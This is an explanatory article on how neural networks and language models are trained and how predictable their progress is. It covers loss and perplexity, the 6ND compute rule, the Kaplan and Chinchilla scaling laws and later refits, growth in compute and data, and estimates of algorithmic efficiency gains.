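# Deep learning progress and the predictability of AI capabilities

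## Neural networks, training, and four things one might predict

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a program learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. The programs are neural networks, and the best known today are large language models, which read and write text and computer code. Within a few years, developers have made these systems more accurate and faster by training larger networks on more data, finding better training methods and getting more computation for their money.

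Part of this progress follows curves smooth enough to extrapolate, so developers can often forecast how well a planned model will predict text. They may still not know what the model will be able to do until it exists. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre for security and emerging technology, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed". Understanding why requires a rough idea of what a neural network is and how training changes it.

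### Layers, weights and gradient descent

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces any negative sum with zero. For example, if a neuron has inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.2, and a constant of 0.1, the sum is 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, which the neuron passes to the next stage. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −1.9 and the neuron would output zero.

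Many neurons side by side make a layer, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Cutting off the negative sums lets later layers build on earlier ones. Without that cutoff, or some other bend in the function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

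The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Their values start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent corrects them in small steps. The training program runs the network on some examples and expresses the error as one number, the loss. It then calculates how steeply a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. Backpropagation finds all these slopes in one backward sweep through the layers. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with new examples.

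As a simple example, suppose there is only one parameter, w, the loss is (w − 3)², and w starts at 0. The slope there is −6. If each step moves w against the slope by a tenth of its size, w goes to 0.6, then 1.08, then about 1.46, and keeps approaching 3, where the loss is zero. Each step uses only the slope at the current value of w, so the program doesn't need the answer in advance. Real training adjusts all the parameters together over many steps. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used 250,000 steps for a standard run and based each step on 512 passages of text.

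Training produces a very long list of numbers, called parameters. No single parameter can be read as a rule of grammar or a fact of geography, even if the trained model gets both right, so nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its parameters the way one can tell what a program does by reading its code.

### Tokens and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The set of possible tokens is the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, Kaplan and colleagues' corpus of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The network turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, transforms these lists layer by layer, and then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the system picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

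Most leading models share an architecture, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Its central step, attention, lets each position in the text draw on the other positions that bear on it. Consider the sentence "Maria dropped the glass and it broke", at the word "it". From the numbers that stand for "it", the network computes a query, roughly a description of what would be useful there. From each word it also computes a key, which describes what that word has to offer, and a value, which is the content it can pass on. Multiplying the query with a key, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score for how well the two match. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose "glass" gets a share of 0.7, "Maria" 0.2 and the other words 0.1 between them.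 The position of "it" then receives a blend of values that is 70% "glass". In symbols,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key; dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing too large when keys are long. The weights that produce queries, keys and values are themselves parameters, so training determines what counts as a match.

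When a transformer predicts text, a mask hides all later positions so that the prediction for a word cannot draw on the word itself. This lets the transformer train on all of the roughly 1,000 next-token predictions in a 1,000-token passage at the same time. The recurrent networks that dominated language processing before 2017 had to process the passage in order. The transformer is therefore well suited to chips that perform many multiplications in parallel, and developers could make it much larger.

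### Pretraining, base models and post-training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. The *International AI Safety Report* describes training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text plausibly, but it is awkward to use because it may continue a question with another question.

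Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from people who compare answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program runs or a sum is right. The parameters stay fixed once training ends. Running the model for a user is called inference, and developers can use extra computation at this stage by letting the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from computation during inference, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs.

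It is partly a matter of interpretation how much the later stages create abilities and how much they only uncover them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes the view that pretraining produces the latent capabilities, and that prompting, further training and reinforcement learning elicit them. He calls this picture simplified and grants that new algorithms can blur the line between the phases.

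### Loss and perplexity

In pretraining, the loss measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that really came next. For each token, take the natural logarithm of that probability and reverse the sign; then average over all tokens. With T tokens and probabilities p₁ to p_T,

loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Suppose a model reads three tokens and had given them these probabilities:

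| Correct next token | Probability from the model | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Token 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Token 3 | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The total is 2.303, and the loss is a third of that, 0.768. A lower loss is better. A probability of 1 would have added nothing to the total, while a probability of 0.001 would have added 6.9, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot.

Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so the loss of 0.768 here gives a perplexity of about 2.15. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity, so "log-perplexity 0.77" and "perplexity 2.15" describe the same performance.

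A model that spreads its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a perplexity of 32,000 and a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.373, the figure that *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists for a well-known set of models with a vocabulary of that size. Better models have a lower loss, but it cannot reach zero, because text is not fully determined by what precedes it. Even a model that can complete "the capital of France is" with near certainty cannot do the same for "my favourite colour is". OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know the lowest achievable loss on its own test data.

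To compare losses, researchers have to measure them on text that the models did not train on, or memorised passages will make the results look better than they should. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this purpose. The text also has to be the same for each model and split into tokens in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores vary with both, which makes models from rival companies hard to compare. The loss also doesn't measure gains in ability that come after pretraining. OpenAI notes that writing out a chain of reasoning drastically improves a model's abilities without changing its perplexity.

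### Counting computation

Larger models and longer training both cost computation, which researchers count in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. (FLOP per second, a different quantity, is the rate at which a chip performs them.) A simple rule gives the total for a training run. When the network processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. The backward sweep that finds the slopes costs about twice as much again, 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes

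C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. Kaplan and colleagues set out this reasoning in 2020, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the rule.

OpenAI's GPT-3 is a convenient example because its developers published both inputs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take ten years on a machine that performs a million billion operations per second.

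The rule ignores the part of attention whose compute grows with the length of the passage. That part was tiny for GPT-3, which processed at most 2,048 tokens at a time, but by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues it would equal all the rest of the compute for a network of the same width that processed about 147,000 tokens at once. The rule also counts one pass over a fixed number of tokens, so it describes pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where the model also has to generate its attempts.

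### How the field got here

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early network whose connections changed with experience, but by 1971 most of the field had turned to hand-written rules, as the news site Transformer recounts in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Networks became central again in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition for labelling photographs. *ImageNet classification with deep convolutional neural networks* reports that the correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017 and trained their larger version in three and a half days on eight chips, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.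 GPT-3 followed in 2020, with ten times the parameters of any earlier model of its kind and, by the rule above, some 14,000 times the computation of that first transformer. It could attempt a new task, such as unscrambling words, from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Earlier systems had typically needed thousands of examples and a separate round of training for each task.

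### Two senses of speed

One of two things people may mean when they call AI "fast" is that a model answers quickly. How long an answer takes depends on the chips, the software and the size of the model, since each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 350 billion for a model like GPT-3. It also depends on the length of the answer, because the model writes tokens one at a time.

Speed can also mean how quickly models improve from one year to the next. The *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Pachocki meant this kind of speed when he called recent progress "surprisingly slow" at the release of GPT-5.5, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. A model that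 reasons at length before answering makes its user wait longer, but it may still be a large step forward in what models can do.

### Four objects of prediction

People who disagree about whether AI progress is predictable are often talking about different quantities. This section distinguishes four of them.

**Average loss.** The forecaster predicts the loss that a model of a given size will reach on held-out text after training on a given amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 as long as data is plentiful, so a loss of 3.00 would fall to about 2.85. Such formulas are called scaling laws. The forecast holds for a specified training run, regardless of when someone carries it out.

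One might predict **the score on a known test**, meaning the share of tasks a future model will get right on a benchmark whose tasks and scoring rule already exist. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, has run forecasting competitions on such scores for real money. CSET reports that the researchers who took part in 2021 dramatically underestimated the scores of 2022, and that their forecasts in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate. A forecast of the loss is not enough to predict the score, because a test may give no credit for a nearly correct answer, such as a sum with one wrong digit.

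**Which new ability a model will have.** This is harder to predict, because the forecaster has to name the ability before anyone has seen it and perhaps before any test for it exists. Researchers call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would have missed it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 turned out to make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, and later models with a lower loss improved sharply at mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these capabilities would appear at those levels of loss. He expects further transformative capabilities as the loss falls again, but says he does not know what they will be.

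**When an ability will arrive.** The date depends on everything above and on factors outside the laboratory, such as how much companies will spend on the next training run and how soon they can get the chips. Pachocki also makes a forecast of this kind, writing that "as soon as 2027" AI could conceivably set off an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one he had just watched in mathematics. Those advances could still happen even if he is wrong about the year.

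## Scaling laws: how loss falls with compute and data

Average loss is the quantity researchers forecast best. They train a series of small models, measure each one's loss on held-out text, fit a formula to the results, and use it to estimate the loss of a larger model that is too expensive to train more than once. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 before it finished training the model. Nearly all of these formulas consist of power laws.

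### Why a power law looks straight

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Suppose the loss L depends on compute C as L = a / C^0.05, where a is a constant. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A loss of 4.00 falls to 3.57 with ten times the compute, to 3.18 with a hundred times and to 2.83 with a thousand times. Each drop is smaller than the one before and requires ten times as much compute.

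On ordinary axes this relation is a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − 0.05 × log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −0.05. A chart with logarithmic axes, where the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100, therefore shows a power law as a straight line, and anyone with a ruler can extend it.

Because loss falls slowly with compute, a small error in forecasting the loss may produce a large error in estimating the compute needed to reach it. With an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 22% more compute, and lowering it by 10% takes about eight times as much.

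### The laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues found such straight lines for language models by varying one factor at a time while keeping the others plentiful. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, and their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The exponent was 0.076 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of text, and 0.050 for compute when the model was the best size for each compute budget.

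The arrangement of the parameters had little effect on the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The loss was higher on kinds of text that the models had not trained on, but by a roughly constant amount, so it fell along with the loss on familiar kinds of text.

The team used these fits to recommend how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and text. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the model should be more than five times as large but trained on less than twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this seems to contradict the exponents, since loss falls faster with extra text than with extra parameters. The explanation is that a larger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach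 a given loss. Developers went on to build very large models without increasing the amount of training text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, yet each trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

### The correction of 2022

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) showed that this advice was wrong, using more than 400 training runs at DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. In one analysis, the team trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. Very small models did poorly because they had too few parameters, and very large ones did poorly because the budget ran out before they had trained on enough text. At each budget, loss therefore fell and then rose as model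 size increased, and the lowest point marked the best size. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at nearly the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and the loss falls further once it is low. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all runs, whatever their length. Partway through such a schedule, the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end there, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Most of the 2020 models were also much smaller, many with under 100 million parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later researchers blamed other choices that mainly affect small models, including which parameters to count.

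Hoffmann's team tested their conclusion at a budget of 10²¹ FLOP. The 2020 rule put the best model size at 4.68 billion parameters, and the new rule put it at 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They then repeated the test with Gopher's compute budget by training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

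### The loss formula, term by term

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are fitted constants.

E is the irreducible term, the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited text because text itself is not fully predictable. Kaplan's power laws have no such term, so taken literally they let the loss approach zero, though his team acknowledged that the lines would have to flatten first. A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps.

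The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Putting in the two models gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute, 6 × N × D | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Irreducible term, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Model-size term, A/N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term, B/D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
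| Predicted loss (sum before rounding) | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, but its additional training data lowers it by 0.088. Its slightly larger compute budget doesn't explain the advantage, because with 1.2 trillion tokens, which would make the two budgets equal, its predicted loss would still be 1.944. The differences look small because most of the loss is E, which scaling can't reduce. The part that scaling can reduce is nearly a fifth lower for Chinchilla than for Gopher.

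### Dividing a budget between parameters and text

The best division of a budget follows from the same formula. With compute fixed at C = 6 × N × D, making the model 1% larger means using 1% less text. The model-size term then shrinks by α percent of itself and the data term grows by β percent of itself. If the gain exceeds the loss, the model should be larger, and if it falls short, smaller. At the best point the two are equal:

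α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Gopher the left side is 0.018 and the right side 0.070, so compute moved from parameters to text would do about four times as much good as it did before. For Chinchilla the sides are 0.028 and 0.046, which is much closer. Combining the condition with C = 6 × N × D shows how the best sizes grow:

best N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), best D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so with four times the compute, the optimal model has twice the parameters and trains on twice the text. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the exponent for the number of parameters and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, which reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

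Developers now often depart from that ratio on purpose, because it minimises the loss for a given training cost but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 received ten times the compute-optimal amount of training. In their simple model of revenue and cost, a developer might profit from training with up to a hundred times the compute-optimal amount.

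### Refitting the constants

For Gopher's compute budget, the Chinchilla formula gave a best size of 40 billion parameters, while the analysis of training curves gave 67 billion. At larger scales, the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, far from the 20 that the team had used. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tried to find out why. They did not have the original data, so they took a published chart in which the colour of each dot encoded a model's loss, extracted the dots from the file, and converted the colours back into numbers. This gave them 240 usable runs, with each loss accurate to about 0.01.

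Their fit to these points gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. B is five times the published value. The table applies three sets of constants to the same two models.

| Constants | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.993 | 1.937 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.967 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.000 | 1.974 |

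All three put Chinchilla ahead, but its predicted advantage shrinks from 0.06 to 0.03. Rounding caused part of the problem. The 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and because the formula raises a number as large as 100 billion to that power, this inflates the data term by about 13%. The original team also mistakenly averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

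The early stop also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

With the new constants, the formula agrees with the other methods on about 20 tokens per parameter. The balance condition holds almost exactly for Chinchilla, with 0.028 on each side. For larger models, though, with budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

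Chinchilla's practical advice has held up better than its constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its guidance. One reason is that, for a fixed amount of compute, loss changes little with model size near the optimum. Even with the flawed published constants, replacing Chinchilla with a 40-billion-parameter model at the same compute would lower the predicted loss by just 0.006. A developer can therefore choose a model well above or below the best size with little effect on loss, but extrapolating the curve to much larger compute budgets depends on the constants.

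### Many formulas fit the same runs

Even carefully fitted scaling laws can give very different predictions at larger scales. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and fitted the five constants in the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

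Some of that spread comes from fitting programs that stop before reaching the best fit, as happened in 2022. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one, to separate this error from real ambiguity. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best implied amounts of compute that differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose that forecasters report the range covered by all nearly optimal fits instead of the usual single curve.

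The shape of the formula is open to doubt as well. If the loss is a model-size term plus a data term, doubling the text must help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated from a large grid of runs how the benefit of one ingredient changes with the other, and found that extra text helps large models more. The older formula was accurate in the middle of the grid and wrong by several percent at the corners, where a small model had read a great deal or a large one very little. Their replacement adds one constant, k:

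L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. The Meta team fitted both formulas to smaller runs and compared their forecasts for larger ones. On Meta's own grid, the new formula reduced the average error for the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. That is a big improvement, given that Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 3% in predicted loss, but it rests on three held-out runs. On another team's grid, with seven held-out runs, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The two formulas also imply different ways to divide a compute budget, with optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100 at the compute of today's largest models. When the Meta team compared both formulas with measured optima, the new one followed the trend more closely.

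### What a scaling law takes for granted

A fitted curve describes one way of building models. A better architecture or training method shifts the curve, so forecasts from the old one will overestimate the loss. Reinforcement learning has its own curves, which the pretraining formula does not cover.

The curve was also fitted to one kind of text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web pages and on computer code and found exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53, so the balance between parameters and text carried over fairly well. The quality of the text can still change the best ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that better text called for fewer tokens per parameter. Nearly all the original runs used less than one full pass through their text, and the formula treats every token as new. A developer who runs short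 of text and repeats it is therefore working outside the conditions under which the curve was fitted.

Extending the line assumes that it stays straight beyond the data. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in theirs, with different slopes when they fitted the smallest, middle and largest compute budgets separately. The bend suggested that the best models at very large budgets might be smaller than a straight line would predict. Runs with an unusual ratio of training data to parameters can also fall far from the fitted curve. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five models trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some with losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute.

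Every point on the curve should come from a well-tuned model. Before training, developers choose the learning rate and other settings, called hyperparameters, and poor choices raise the loss. Lourie and colleagues tested the effect of tuning by fitting a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checking it on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

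Small models need this much searching because good settings for them are rare. About 8% of the combinations of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws break down in small models, but this experiment suggests that poor tuning caused much of the apparent breakdown. The search is practical because 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters use about as much compute as one run at a billion.

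Forecasts far beyond the data were unreliable even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly to separate samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because each sample gave a different value for E, the irreducible loss. Small models' losses are so far above E that they barely constrain it, but E makes up most of the loss of very large models.

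The team had the same difficulty when they compared two transformer designs. Both contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a workable range. The first design places these layers before each main computation, and the second places them after it. The first design worked better at all the sizes tested. When the team let each design have its own E, the extended curves crossed, with the second design better at larger sizes. When they assumed the same E for both, the curves did not cross. They recommended the first design because of the results near the tested sizes and because it was easier to tune. The method also requires the training text to stay the same, so they do not offer it for choosing between datasets.

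### How fast compute is growing

Training compute rose about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. For AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI finds that compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. The recent figures also point to spending as the main source of growth, since the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year.

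Increasing compute fivefold lowers the loss only modestly. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, and with parameters and training text in the best proportion, the reducible part of the loss is proportional to C^−0.18, where C is training compute. Five times the compute therefore removes about a quarter of the reducible part, which would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss from 1.974 to about 1.935, or by 2%. Better methods would lower it further.

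Growth of 5 times a year may be hard to sustain. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand faster than the world total because others still own much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI expects they may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more on total chip production. Speeding up that production would be difficult because yearly capital spending on AI is already approaching a trillion dollars.

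### How much text is left

If training compute grows fivefold each year, compute-optimal training requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and repeated training on the same text. They gave an 80% chance that developers would exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. Training small models on extra text would bring the date forward, they estimated, to 2027 at 5 times the compute-optimal amount of text and to 2025 at 100 times.

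If text runs out, D stops growing and the data term B/D^β in the loss formula stays constant. Larger models can still shrink the model-size term. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could yield as much improvement as a further hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, after which the loss would level off. They left out private messages, images, video and AI-written text. As of 2024, training on AI-written text had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming.

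In 2022, members of the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock fivefold because carefully filtered web pages had proved at least as useful as books and scientific papers. They raised it by another factor of two to five because training models on the same text several times did little harm.

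## Better algorithms: the same result from less compute

Developers keep finding better ways to build models, and researchers measure these improvements by the compute they save. If an old method needs 3 × 10²³ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 10²³, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3.

A developer can use the saving to make training cheaper, or keep the old budget and get a better model. At the same budget, the new method reaches the loss that the old one would reach with three times the compute, so researchers say the developer's effective compute has tripled. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, tripling effective compute multiplies the reducible part of Chinchilla's loss by 3^−0.18, or 0.82, which lowers the predicted loss from 1.974 to 1.946.

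This arithmetic assumes that the gain is a factor of 3 at every compute budget. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the new method's line then runs parallel to the old one, a fixed distance to the left. Most estimates of how fast methods improve also rely on the gain being the same at every budget, which may be wrong for the inventions that mattered most.

### Estimating a yearly rate

The simplest way to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress is to pick a result and track how much compute it takes to reach it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt published image networks and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012 (cited in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*). But the estimate depends heavily on the result chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute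 needed to label 60% of photographs correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 84% halved every 5.4 months and for 88% every three weeks.

To avoid choosing a threshold, Ho's team added time to the Chinchilla formula. They assumed that better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more text than it really has, and that both of these effective quantities grow exponentially:

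effective N = N × e^(g × years), effective D = D × e^(h × years)

Since compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. For example, if effective parameters and effective text each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The team fitted this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Larger compute budgets contributed even more to progress over the same period.

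The method assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any given date. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, calls this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the error could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the central estimate is still about 3 times a year, but the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

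### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Loss on old text collections is also a narrow measure of what recent models can do. Benchmarks cover more, but the best models often reach the top of a new one within a year or two, so no single benchmark covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

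score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The team set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, then fitted all the other values to 1,324 scores. The estimated capabilities were 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, which give predicted scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with difficulty 2.65 and the same slope, the predicted scores would be 26% and 50%. Because all the capabilities are on one scale, two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with rescaled numbers.

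To estimate efficiency, the team first measured how much capability extra compute buys when the method stays the same. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that differ mainly in size, and found on average that

capability = 0.168 × ln(compute) + b

The constant b, which measures the quality of the method, rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Raising capability that much with compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute, or e^(0.297/0.168), so the estimated gain from better methods is 6-fold a year. These models' capability rose by 0.55 a year in total, so better methods would account for slightly more than half of their progress.

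The uncertainty is large because the slope of 0.168 comes from only 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 models would give a gain of 4 times a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models would give 20 times. Extra compute improved the Llama 3.1 models less, which leaves more of the general progress to be explained by better methods. Across all three families, the estimates range from no gain to 50 times a year. The team also estimated the gain for the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and got 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

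### Which inventions made the difference

Neither calculation identifies the inventions behind the trend. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them by experiment. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version, adjusting the learning rate each time. They then compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

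| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each main computation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | The 2017 transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside the neurons | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Standard layer normalisation | 1.09 |
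| Newer learning-rate schedules | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05 |

When the team put four older components back at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, well below the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the individual losses. They explain that the parts of a modern design work well together, so an old part does more damage in a new network than among other old parts. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, and a direct comparison of single training runs gave 2.7.

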